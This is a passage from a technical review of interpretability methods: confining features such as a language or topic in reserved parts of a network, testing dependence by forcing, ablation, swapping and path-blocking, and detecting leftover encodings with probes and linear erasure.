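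Leakage in the 64-million-weight model stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. Leakage fell steadily as the model grew from 8 to 64 million weights, even though the reserved part shrank from an eighth of the hidden units to about 3%.

These figures probably make the separation look cleaner than it is. Removing part of a network can make some words far too improbable, which raises the loss even if the network retains most of the relevant knowledge. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other tests by adjusting the overall probability the model assigns to each token, but not when measuring leakage. A model also learns far more from the first million tokens of a language than from a later million, so 0.7% of the tokens can account for much more than 0.7% of the learning.

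Even when the loss is high, the rest of the network may still be able to tell Spanish from English. The weights that turn tokens into vectors were trained on all the text, and Spanish uses many tokens that English doesn't, so a probe could probably still identify the language, as in the invented network C.

### Where the gradients go

If absorption occurs, unlabelled Spanish should mainly change the reserved part. To test this, Shilov and colleagues ran new stories without masks through a bilingual model trained with complete labels, and measured the size of the gradients relative to the size of the weights. For Spanish stories, the relative gradients were larger in the reserved part than in the rest of the model, while for English stories they were smaller.

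However, the rest of the network received gradients nearly as large from Spanish as from English, which is hard to reconcile with so little leakage. The researchers suggest that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size. Relative size can also mislead because the reserved part is small. If all weights are about equally large, the rest of the network has at least five times the total size, so it can change more overall while changing by a smaller fraction. The gradients are therefore consistent with absorption but do not establish it, and the comparison with filtering is better evidence.

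### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

In the second experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. The labels came from Wikipedia's topic classifier, which assigns topics to whole articles, so biology in an article on medicine could easily go unlabelled. They compared masking with two filters, a narrow one that removed only biology articles and a broad one that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science.

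The table shows how much compute an ordinary model would need to match each model's loss, as a share of the compute that model used.

| Test articles | Masking, reserved part removed | Narrow filter | Broad filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1% | 4–5% | 4–5% |
| Medicine, chemistry, earth science | 62% | 93% | 33% |
| General topics | 95% | 110% | 115% |

Masking removed the most biology, with a loss of about 5% on general topics. The filtered models did better than the ordinary one on those topics because they were trained on more general text with the same computing power. The 1% is a slight extrapolation, since the smallest model used to fit the conversion had about 2% of the largest model's computing power.

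The middle row suggests that the reserved part absorbed more than biology. The narrowly filtered model, trained without biology articles, lost only 7% on neighbouring subjects, while the masked model lost 38%. Some knowledge of medicine and chemistry had probably collected in the reserved part, much as Oregon gathered in California's entry. As well as catching unlabelled biology, absorption can catch related knowledge that the developer wants to keep.

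Even before the reserved part was removed, the model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the computing power. Some of the apparent success in confining biology therefore came from the model never learning it well. In a looser version, the researchers reserved four times as many hidden units and let biology articles change some shared weights. This raised the figure to 70% before removal, but also raised it from 1% to 12% afterwards.

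### How masking differs from an auxiliary loss

Under masking, a labelled text about dogs can't change any weight outside the reserved part. With an auxiliary loss on a dog flag, the task loss still trains those weights on the same text, and so still trains any other encoding of dogs that helps with the task. Any second copies that fade in that setup, as Ye and Cui reported, must therefore fade for some reason other than masked gradients.

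Masking gives the developer less control than an auxiliary loss over what the reserved part represents. An auxiliary loss specifies which value means "dogs", so the developer can read or clamp the flag. Masking determines where the network learns something, but not how the network encodes it. Masking also keeps the label out of the forward pass, so the model can't learn to rely on information that only the label contains, as Ye and Cui's model could during label injection.

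In GRAM, Roland and colleagues varied how often stories on a special topic could change the core. When these stories never changed the core, the model scored 0.88 on them with the matching module and 0.69 without it. When they always did, the scores rose to 1.04 and 0.89. Without the restriction, most of the ability ended up in the core as well. The differences look small because children's stories use much the same language whatever the topic, and even models trained without any stories on a topic scored 0.78 on it.

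### Larger models and missing labels

Roland and colleagues also trained GRAM models with 50 million to 5 billion weights on web text, code and papers, with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Removing modules gave results close to filtering at every size, although the researchers trained only one model of each type at 2 and 5 billion weights. All the special texts had labels, so these runs show that confinement works at larger scale but don't test absorption.

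Roland and colleagues tested missing labels only at 400 million weights. With half of the labels missing, the model scored 0.60 on the special topics after they removed its modules, compared with 0.85 for filtering. Unlabelled text had trained the whole network with every module on. This probably didn't lower the score by making the core depend on the modules for everything, because the core still scored 0.96 on general text without them. They think absorption explains the lower score but say they haven't tested this directly.

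### Masking when the copies already exist

In all of these experiments, masking began before the model had learned the feature. Masking can stop new copies from forming, but something else has to make an existing copy fade. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to move hazardous knowledge within models that were already trained, including ones with 26 and 35 billion weights. These models' layers contain many small subnetworks called *experts*, and a *router* chooses a few of them for each token.

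Jin and colleagues added eight experts to each layer, copied from those that hazardous text activated unusually often. They then trained only the new experts on hazardous text and only the original ones on general text. In the full method, the new experts were off during training on general text. The researchers expected the hazardous knowledge in the original experts to fade because training no longer reinforced it.

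Removing the new experts only partly removed the hazardous knowledge. One model, Intern-S2, originally answered 83.4% of questions on hazardous biology correctly, where guessing would score 25%. After training with gradient masking alone, it still scored 68.4% without the new experts, keeping about three quarters of its original margin over guessing. Also switching the new experts off for general text and training the router to send hazardous text to them lowered the score to 64.3%. These figures come from single training runs.

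Even this drop may overstate how much the old copies eroded. Before training, Jin and colleagues had weakened the original experts from which they made the copies, which caused some of the loss. On the other hand, they froze the attention layers, so any hazardous knowledge there couldn't fade. They needed a separate unlearning step, which directly disrupted the remaining knowledge, to lower the score to 29.6%. The same step lowered the original model's score to 33.3% without any relocation.

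## Testing by intervention whether later computation uses the source

Jin and colleagues removed the new experts and questioned the model again to measure how much hazardous knowledge remained. Researchers can also test whether a network uses a source by forcing it to a chosen value, replacing its value with one from a different input, or changing it for only one later layer. These tests measure different things, and two of them can give opposite results on the same network.

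### Four ways to interfere with a signal

Let s be the signal's value on an input x. Let f(x; s := v) be the network's output when a researcher overwrites s with v and runs the later layers as usual, and let L be the loss.

*Forcing* compares the outputs with the signal clamped on and clamped off:

effect = f(x; s := on) − f(x; s := off)

If the effect isn't zero, the signal can change the output, as in Ye and Cui's clamping test. The network may still not need the signal.

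*Ablation* removes the signal's information on ordinary inputs:

effect = average of [L(x; s := s₀) − L(x)]

Here s₀ is a value that should carry no information about the feature. If s₀ is well chosen, a large effect shows that the network depends on the signal, because its other sources can't fully replace the signal.

*Swapping* is activation patching applied to the signal, which takes its value from another input, x′, for which the feature is different:

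effect = f(x; s := s(x′)) − f(x)

The network produced the swapped-in value when run on x′, so later layers are more likely to process it normally than they would an invented value. If the output moves towards the right answer for x′, later layers take the feature from the signal. A swap supplies false information, though, so it can't show how the network would perform without any information about the feature.

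*Path-blocking* changes the signal for a single reader r, such as one layer or attention head:

effect = average of [L(x; s := s₀ for r only) − L(x)]

The researcher computes what component r would have output if the signal had its neutral value, then substitutes that for r's actual output in an ordinary run. Every other component that uses the signal still receives it unchanged, so the effect shows how much the network depends on r in particular to read the signal.

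In the flag experiment, the position loss trained every layer to keep the flags correct, so some layers may read the dogs flag only to keep it at its target value. The flag in the last layer also feeds directly into the output weights, so it could raise the probability of "puppy" without any layer having used it. Blocking these paths separately would show whether the flag affects the model's processing of the text or only the output probabilities at the end.

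### When forcing and ablation disagree

Suppose a network has to decide whether a text is about dogs. A flag s and the network's own encoding b both carry the answer exactly, as 1 for dogs and −1 otherwise. The network computes

z = 4s + 3b

where z is the log-odds that the text is about dogs, so a positive z means "dogs". The table shows what happens on a dog text when a researcher changes only the flag. On other texts all the signs are reversed, and the accuracy and loss are the same. The last row assumes that half of all texts are about dogs.

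| Value given to the flag | z | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own value, 1 | 7 | 100% | 0.001 |
| A neutral value, 0 | 3 | 100% | 0.049 |
| The false value, −1 | −1 | 0% | 1.313 |
| The value from a random text | 7 or −1 | 50% | 0.657 |

Forcing the flag to the false value makes every answer wrong, but ablating it with a neutral value changes no answers. Like the invented network B, this network follows a false flag but has another working way to reach the answer.

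Whether an intervention shows an effect also depends on the measure. In the second row, accuracy stays at 100% while the loss rises from 0.001 to 0.049, because the network has become less certain. A measure that counts only changed answers, such as Debot and Marra's Sidechannel Independence Score, would show no change here.

The last row is the most misleading. Taking the flag from a random text removes its information about the current text, as an ablation should, but the network still relies on the flag, which is now wrong half the time. The loss rises to 0.657, close to the 0.693 of guessing. A researcher who ran only this test would conclude that the network can't do the task without the flag, although it can do it perfectly.

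### What to put in the signal's place

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place the three usual replacements on a single scale: zero, the average, and a value from another input, which researchers call *resampling*. They take two inputs that differ only in the feature. Let m be the midpoint between the signal's values on the two inputs, and let Δ be its value on the second minus its value on the first. Overwriting the signal on the first input with v then has the *dose*

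λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the signal unchanged, 0 sets it halfway between its original value and its value on the other input, and −1 sets it to the other input's value.

For a dogs flag that is 1 on a dog text and 0 on its partner, m is 0.5 and Δ is −1. Setting the flag to zero on the dog text has a dose of −1, the same as a complete swap. If only 10% of texts are about dogs, the flag's average is 0.1, and replacing the flag with this average has a dose of −0.8, which is nearly as extreme. The neutral value is 0.5, but a well-trained flag might rarely take that value, so later layers could respond to it unpredictably.

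Zero can also be far outside a unit's usual range. Suppose a unit is 10.1 on dog texts and 9.9 on others. A swap moves it by 0.2, but zeroing it on a dog text moves it by 10.1, about 50 times as far, and the dose is −100. Any resulting damage is weak evidence of how the network uses the difference between 10.1 and 9.9. If a unit is 10 on every text and later layers use it as a constant, zeroing it could ruin the model's predictions about dogs even though the unit carries no information about dogs. Replacing it with its average would change nothing.

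In the language models that Ahmad and colleagues tested, the same replacement had a different dose on each pair of inputs. The dose was largest when the unit's two values were close together, because the formula divides by the difference between them. Replacing a unit with its average was roughly neutral on average across all pairs, but often far from neutral on individual pairs. An average drop in performance can therefore combine the effects of mild and severe disturbances.

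Comparing an ablation with random changes of the same size is one way to check for damage caused by unfamiliar values. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) does this for an image network, using random changes made in the same place but unrelated to what the ablated part had computed. If a random change does as much harm as the ablation, the harm is not evidence that the network needed the ablated information. The random concepts in Basu and colleagues' test of Steerling served a similar purpose.

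The safest approach is to try several replacement values. If replacing the signal with zero, its average or a resampled value causes a large drop in performance in every case, and random changes of the same size don't, the network probably needs the signal. If only resampling causes a large drop, as in the example above, the network may just be using the false information in the resampled value.

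### When later layers make up for the loss

An ablation can also make a signal look less important than it was, because later layers compensate for its removal. This is called *self-repair*, and McGrath and colleagues named it the *Hydra effect* after observing it in the language model Chinchilla 7B. In a well-known case, GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". When researchers ablate the attention heads that supply "Mary", other heads contribute more to the right answer.

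One explanation is that the model has backups that switch on when the main source fails. Ahmad and colleagues propose instead that some later units always counteract an earlier unit, in proportion to its strength. On this view, removing the earlier unit also removes this opposition, so the output falls by less than expected even though no backup has switched on.

The two explanations matter for dependence, because an ablation can give the same result in both cases:

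- A flag adds 5 to the score of the right answer, and a counterweight that responds to the flag subtracts 2. The total is 3. Without the flag, both contributions vanish and the total is 0.
- A flag adds 5 and a backup is silent. Without the flag, the backup adds 2, so the total falls from 5 to 2.

In both networks the flag contributes 5, but removing it lowers the score by only 3. Without the flag, the first network has no information about dogs, while the second still has some. A researcher can tell them apart by setting the flag to a neutral value and checking whether the output still differs between dog texts and other texts.

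Ahmad and colleagues tested their explanation on four language models that judged whether statements were true. In each model they found one or two neurons that strongly influenced its answer. Replacing these neurons' values with those from a matching statement of the opposite kind lowered the average margin between the right and wrong answers by 53% to 57%. The models still favoured the right answer on average, so they must also have used other sources to reach it.

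The researchers then applied different doses to these neurons and measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the right answer. They describe a unit's contribution as

E = own + γ·λ

The slope γ is negative for a counterweight and positive for a unit that passes on the earlier neurons' signal. A counterweight should follow a straight line, whereas a backup that switches on only after a failure should stay flat at first and then rise. Of the 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses also explained 65% to 91% of the variation in results at two intermediate doses, depending on the model.

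The straight lines are weaker evidence against backups than they appear, because each point is an average over hundreds of statements. If a backup switched on at a different dose for each statement, the individual responses would be steps, but their average could still be close to a line. Many of the units already opposed the right answer in undisturbed runs, which is stronger evidence because we would expect this of a counterweight but not of an idle backup.

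The constant "own" also deserves more attention than the slope, because at a dose of zero the main neurons carry no information about whether the statement is true, so anything a unit still contributes must come from elsewhere. A unit with own = 1 and γ = −3 contributes −2 in an ordinary run and +1 at a dose of zero, so it is both a counterweight and a working second source. The finding that self-repair comes largely from counterweights therefore doesn't rule out redundant encodings. That finding also comes from a single task, with units chosen because their output weights favoured or suppressed words such as "true" and "false".

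Similar opposition occurs between whole layers in ordinary runs. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. The average was about −0.2 in five of the seven model families, so each layer partly cancelled what the previous one had added. The pattern was absent early in training and developed later.

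When the researchers doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer sometimes added a vector in the direction of what was missing, most clearly in the early layers. They caution that the second effect may come from a different mechanism. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* also reports compensation in an image network, and finds that it depends on what the removed part had computed rather than on the size of the disturbance.

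These corrections can make forcing, as well as ablation, understate a signal's influence, because the next layer may cancel part of a value forced at a single layer. Patrawala and colleagues suggest this is one reason steering often needs very large changes, but they didn't test it. The cancellation is less likely to have affected the flag experiment, because Ye and Cui forced their flags at every layer. They also used Phi-3-Mini, and the Phi family was one of the two in which neighbouring layers didn't systematically oppose each other.

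### Swaps that open an unused path

A swap can produce an effect through a path that the network never uses on ordinary inputs. Makelov and colleagues warned of this for swaps that change only one direction in a layer's activations.

Suppose a and d are two entries of a layer. Entry a is 1 on dog texts and −1 on others, but no later layer reads it. Entry d is 0 on every text, but if it were 1, later layers would make the model produce text about dogs. Swapping either entry alone between two texts has no effect, because a does not influence later layers and d has the same value in both texts.

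Now a researcher swaps the activations only along the diagonal direction that mixes a and d equally. On a text about tax law, the activations are (−1, 0), and on a dog text they are (1, 0). The difference between them is (2, 0), and the part of this difference that lies along the diagonal is (1, 1). Adding it to the tax text gives

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The entry d is now 1, and the model writes about dogs. The researcher has moved real information from an entry that nothing reads to one that normally never varies. On ordinary texts, the diagonal direction does not carry the feature to later layers, though this result makes it look as if it does.

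Other researchers have disputed how far this warning applies to real findings. Ahmad and colleagues mention the dispute without settling it. They also cite 2026 work by Vaidyanathan and colleagues in which the effects of a swap included interactions that grew with the size of the change. The risk is greatest when an algorithm searches for a direction whose swap changes the answer, because the search can find a misleading mixture as easily as a real direction.

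*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses such a search to study how language models represent whether an answer is correct. It looks for a small set of directions along which swapping activations between correct and incorrect answers flips the model's prediction, and concludes that at most five dimensions are involved. The example above shows why this is stronger evidence that five dimensions are enough to change the prediction than that the model normally uses those five.

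A reserved flag is safer in this respect because researchers know its exact location and can swap whole entries. If they swap all 16 of Ye and Cui's entries between two real texts, each value will be one that the model produced in that place. The combination with the other activations is still new, so testing the flag on texts near the borderline between "dogs" and "no dogs" remains useful.

### Steering that doesn't need the signal

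Steering can work even in a model that never uses the steered direction, because any change to the residual stream can reach the output weights unless a later layer cancels it. For example, adding a large enough vector in the direction of the output weights for "dog" would make almost any transformer write "dog", whether or not its layers use a dogs signal.

The most direct control is to repeat the intervention in a model without the signal. For the flag experiment, this means clamping the same 16 entries in the original Phi-3-Mini and in a copy trained on the same texts without flags. If neither model's output follows the clamped values, the training with flags must have created the effect. If either does, clamping is much weaker evidence of what the flags added.

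When no such model is available, random directions in the same model are a weaker substitute. Cho and colleagues used them as controls when they steered models along a direction that distinguished correct from incorrect answers. On Qwen2-7B, steering changed the rate of false answers by 9.1 points. Random controls can show that an effect is specific to the chosen direction, but not that the model relied on that direction before the intervention.

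Cho and colleagues separately tested whether the direction is necessary by erasing it, and found that a probe could no longer tell correct answers from incorrect ones. To show that the model itself needs the direction, they would have to compare its answers before and after the erasure.

Steering also tends to change more than its target. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known tense, voice, sentiment and subject area, then looked for features in two language models that corresponded to these properties. Most features predicted only one property, yet steering the best feature for a property often changed several others. Turning on a dogs flag might therefore change a model's tone or tense as well as make it write about dogs. Measuring only how often dogs appear would miss these changes, so a forcing test should also record outputs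 that the signal isn't meant to affect.

### How much one input adds to another

Networks that combine two kinds of input gave researchers an early way to measure dependence on each. Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, studied networks with one branch for each input. The branches exchanged information at several layers, and the network averaged their separate predictions. In one task, the inputs were colour and depth video of hand gestures.

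To find out how much the colour branch relied on depth, the researchers replaced what it received from the depth branch with the average from training. If A is the colour branch's normal accuracy and A′ is its accuracy after the replacement, the *conditional utilisation rate* of depth given colour is

u(depth | colour) = (A − A′)/A

For one gesture network, this rate was 0.63, meaning that the colour branch lost 63% of its accuracy without information from the depth branch. The rate of colour given depth was 0.01, so the depth branch lost only 1% without information from the colour branch. The missing information was replaced with an average that the branches had probably never received in training, which might have exaggerated the first figure. But a similar replacement hardly affected the depth branch, so unfamiliar values don't always cause a large drop.

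Wu and colleagues think that a network comes to rely on whichever input it can learn from fastest and then stops learning from the other, which is close to gradient starvation. As a check, they trained networks on two identical copies of the same input. The difference between the two rates averaged about zero over many training runs, so the networks had no general preference for one branch. With different inputs, the average difference was about 0.4 for gestures, 0.3 for coloured digits and 0.1 for pictures of 3D objects. A stronger penalty on the size of the weights made the imbalance worse, as the toy model of weight decay suggests.

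The researchers then tried to correct the imbalance by giving extra training steps to whichever input the network was learning from more slowly. The table shows the effect on accuracy.

| Task | Best network with one input | Ordinary training on both | Balanced training on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured and grey digits | 99.1% | 45.3% | 91.0% |
| 3D objects | 89.3% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| Gestures, trained from scratch | 77.6% | 79.8% | 80.2% |

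Balanced training made a large difference only on the digits, where colour predicted the digit during training but hardly predicted it afterwards. On gestures, the gain was smaller than the spread between runs. A network can apparently depend much more on one input than on the other with almost no harm, as long as that input stays reliable.

Later researchers changed the measure so that they could follow it during training. *MILES* (2025) compares the performance M of the whole network with its performance on one input:

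u(A) = [M(A and B) − M(B)]/M(A and B)

Like any ablation, this formula can't detect that a network uses a source when another source can replace it. If a network scores 90% with both inputs and also 90% with either one alone, both rates are zero, although the network uses its inputs. A low rate therefore means that an input adds little when the other is present, though it may still influence the output.

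### Cameras and the speedometer

In one study of driving systems, the supplied signal mattered far more than the camera images from which the networks were supposed to plan. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, tested planners that used these images to predict a car's path over the next three seconds. Many of the planners also received the car's speed, acceleration and rate of turning. The researchers compared each predicted path with the path a human driver had taken to score it.

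They took a trained planner called VAD and changed one of its inputs at a time.

| Change to the input | Average distance from the human's path | Predicted collisions | Predicted contact with the edge of the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| All camera pictures blank | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| Speed halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% |
| Speed set to zero | 6.16 m | 7.98% | 1.23% |

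When given blank pictures, VAD could no longer detect any objects or road markings, but its planned path moved only 9 cm further from the human's on average. Halving the speed it was given increased the average distance between the two paths almost ninefold. A small network that received the car's status and a driving command but no pictures planned paths that averaged 0.35 m from the human's, slightly closer than VAD's with all its inputs.

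The test scenes explain much of this. The car was driving straight ahead in about 74% of the data, so continuing at the current speed was usually a good plan. The average distance also understates how much the cameras contributed, since blanking them increased collisions by about two thirds and contact with the edge of the road by half.

The comparison between cameras and speed is unfair because the tests differ in kind. A blank picture removes information, while half the true speed is false information. Setting the speed to zero also supplies a value instead of removing the signal. It indicates that the car is standing still, and VAD accordingly predicted an almost stationary path, which is also why contact with the edge of the road became rarer. The results clearly show that VAD followed the speed signal, but not how well it could have planned from the pictures if the speed had been missing.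 Testing that would have required a replacement that the planner processed as "speed unknown".

Li and colleagues trained separate planners without the car's status. VAD's average distance was then 1.25 m, but their own simpler planner's was 0.55 m, so pictures alone can support much better planning than VAD's result suggests. When they also gave the simpler planner the car's status, its distance fell to 0.35 m and its picture features changed. The features had been strongest in front of the car, but were now strongest close around it and often behind it. The researchers infer that the planner given the car's status had learned almost nothing useful from the pictures. This inference fits the evidence from models that received a feature as an input from the start, but it rests on inspecting a few feature maps, without a probe.

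All these figures come from 2023 planners tested on recorded drives, where the planner's decisions couldn't affect what happened next. A planner might depend on its cameras quite differently if its mistakes affected the rest of the drive.

### Can an influence still be withdrawn halfway through?

The location of an intervention matters as well as its type. Once a later layer has read a signal, removing the signal from its original place may not undo its influence. Wang and Lu measured this in image classifiers, using backgrounds and other misleading cues that they could remove from the images.

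For each picture, they ran the network once with the cue and once without it. They then repeated the first run, but at one layer they replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the second run. Let z be the score of the class that the network originally chose. The *withdrawability* of the cue at layer l is

W = [z(with cue) − z(after replacement at l)] / [z(with cue) − z(without cue)]

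Suppose the score is 10 with the cue and 4 without it. If replacing the activations at an early layer lowers the score to 5, W is 5/6, or about 0.83, so most of the cue's influence can still be removed at that layer. If the same replacement at a later layer lowers the score only to 9.5, W is about 0.08.

Wang and Lu also measured *locality*, the share of the difference between the two runs that remains at the cue's location. They tested two kinds of network on Waterbirds and on UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object can be misleading. In 80% to 89% of cases, locality declined before withdrawability did. The cue's influence had spread to other locations, but replacing the activations at the original location could still undo most of it. In 86% to 93% of cases, withdrawability later fell and stayed low, which Wang and Lu call *lock-in*. This typically happened between 57%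 and 66% of the way through the network.

Many vision transformers compute their final answer from a single global token that doesn't belong to any part of the picture. Wang and Lu's replacement never changes that token, so lock-in is unavoidable in these networks, and W must be zero by the last layer. The informative result is how early lock-in happens. When W is low, the cue can still influence the answer, but that influence no longer depends on the activations at the cue's original location.

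The researchers used these measurements to train a small module that corrects for the cue. For each picture, it chooses a layer before lock-in and replaces what is at the cue's location with an estimate of what would be there without the cue. On Waterbirds, this raised accuracy on the worst-handled combination of bird and background from 75.8% to 93.8%, averaged over the two kinds of network. Making the correction at the same layer for every picture gave 91.4%. The method needs to know where the cue is, so it can't correct for cues that nobody has identified.

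The same problem could affect a test of a dogs flag. If researchers ablated the flag only at layer 20, they would miss any dependence that came from earlier layers reading it and storing the result elsewhere. If they ablated it only at layer 5, later layers might write it back, since the position loss trained them to keep it correct. Researchers would therefore need to overwrite the flag at every layer. They would also need to overwrite it at every token, because attention could otherwise bring in information from the flag that was stored at earlier tokens.

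## Testing whether the feature is still encoded elsewhere

Suppose researchers overwrite the dogs flag at every layer and token, and the model then predicts texts about dogs badly. Its old encoding of dogs may have eroded, or it may still be there but not be used by any later layer. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to probe the rest of the activations. But a probe can find information that the model doesn't use, and it can miss information stored in a form the probe can't decode.

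### How much the probe learns by itself

Researchers train a probe on labelled examples, so it may learn part of the task instead of finding the answer in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, from 45 possible tags, using the activations of ELMo, an older language model. For the *control task*, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. A probe can only learn these tags by memorising each word's tag. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones.

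| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

All three probes predicted the real tags equally well, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could have done so largely by memorising them. Dropout, then the most popular way to regularise probes, did little to prevent memorisation.

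The control also changed a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer only because individual words are easier to identify there. This could also affect comparisons of a model before and after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning makes individual words harder to identify at layer 10, a dogs probe will do worse even if the model's concept of dogs is intact. A suitable control would label each text by whether it contains any word from a random list. If those labels become as hard to read as "dogs", the dogs flag explains little of the drop.

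*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that random tags don't isolate what the probe learns, because the activations identify the word and so help with any labelling of words. Its own method, which probes a language model through a prompt, scored 74.5% on random tags. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead counts the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, including the bits that describe the probe. A probe that memorises takes more bits to describe, so it scores poorly and no control task is needed.

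Researchers still use control tasks, but now design them around whatever cue a probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether copying an activation into another run will produce the right answer. Copying works more often for activations from early in the model's reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. The real probes did better in all 50 cases.

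Length may be a similar cue in Ye and Cui's texts. A text that had to cover more features was probably longer, and it was also more likely to have the dogs label, so a probe could partly predict the label from length. Shuffling the labels among texts of similar length would show how much of the probe's accuracy comes from length.

### Removing a feature and watching the output

Even a selective probe shows only that information is present. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses a property by removing it from the activations. They trained a linear probe to predict the property, removed the directions the probe used, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always choosing the most common label.

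They applied this method to the last layer of BERT, a language model that predicts a word from the words on both sides. In the test below, BERT could also see the word it had to predict, and it was right 94% of the time. The last column shows a control in which they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of the most common label | Directions removed | Word prediction afterwards | With random directions removed |
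|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

BERT evidently relied on part-of-speech information, since removing it did far more damage than removing random directions. Probes could also detect the starts of phrases, yet removing that information did no harm. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal, though six is too few to establish much. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because the method removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, which would badly damage almost any model.

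Even if removing a feature at one point in a network does no harm, the network may still use it elsewhere. For example, information about where phrases start may be unnecessary in the last layer because earlier layers have already used it. The effect of removal also depends on the type of input. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%.

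Later layers can also restore information that researchers remove. When researchers removed part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, the accuracy of probes on later layers fell by only 6 to 13 points. It fell by 17 to 46 points when they removed the information from a layer in the second half of the network.

### What linear erasure guarantees

*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repeated probing with a formula. The formula is based on a theorem about *linear guardedness*, which means that no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess. By the theorem, this is true exactly when the average activation vector is the same for every label.

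If dog texts and other texts have the same average activation vector, a linear probe can't do better than giving every text the same score. The probe's average score on a group of texts is its score on their average activation vector, so both groups have the same average score. For a *convex* loss such as cross-entropy, the average loss on each group is at least as large as the loss at that average score.

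To make the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible, LEACE replaces each activation vector x with

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average vector, and W rescales the activations to vary equally in every direction. P keeps only the part correlated with the label, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a yes/no feature, this removes at most one direction, whereas Elazar and colleagues removed 36 to hide where phrases start. The paper also describes *concept scrubbing*, which applies the formula at every layer in turn so that later layers can't easily restore the feature.

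LEACE's guarantee doesn't rule out every accurate linear classifier. Suppose an activation is 0 on every text that isn't about dogs, while on dog texts it is 1 in 90% of cases and −9 in the other 10%. Both averages are 0, so LEACE changes nothing and a probe trained with cross-entropy learns nothing. But labeling a text "dogs" whenever the activation is above 0.5 gives the right answer 95% of the time if half of the texts are about dogs. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that, in general, equal averages don't prevent a linear score from ranking the two groups correctly.

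Nonlinear encodings can survive completely. Suppose two activations are both 1 or both −1 on dog texts, with equal probability. On other texts, one is 1 and the other is −1, with either order equally likely. Each activation averages 0 for both labels, so no linear probe can improve on a guess. But their product is 1 on dog texts and −1 on all others, and a network's next layer could easily compute it.

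Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, used LEACE to erase linear information about the background after the ninth layer of DINOv2, a vision model, while training it on Waterbirds. They scored probes by the chance that a random picture with a water background ranks above a random one with a land background, so guessing scores 0.5. At that layer, a new linear probe scored 0.59, but a nonlinear one scored above 0.98. Two layers later, the background could be decoded with linear probes again.

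Fel and colleagues also found that training can move a feature to a new direction, so that a probe trained beforehand fails but a newly trained linear probe works. They recommend trying the original probe first, then a new linear probe, a nonlinear probe, and finally other layers. *Refit the Probe* (2026) likewise argues that removing a single direction doesn't test whether a network needs the feature. In one case it reports, a nonlinear probe did no better than a linear one (0.525 versus 0.560), so a low linear score doesn't always mean the feature is encoded nonlinearly.

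### What the other activations add to the signal

A probe on everything except the flag measures how much the other activations reveal by themselves. It doesn't measure how much they add once the flag is known. Let F be the feature, S the signal and R the remaining activations. The amount they add is the conditional mutual information

I(F; R | S) = H(F | S) − H(F | S, R)

where H is the remaining uncertainty about F in bits. The table compares the two quantities for a feature that is present in half of the texts.

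| Signal | Other activations | What they reveal alone, I(F; R) | What they add to the signal, I(F; R \| S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | A full copy of the feature | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Always right | Nothing about the feature | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Wrong on a random 10% of texts | Only a mark on the texts where the signal is wrong | 0 bits | 0.47 bits |

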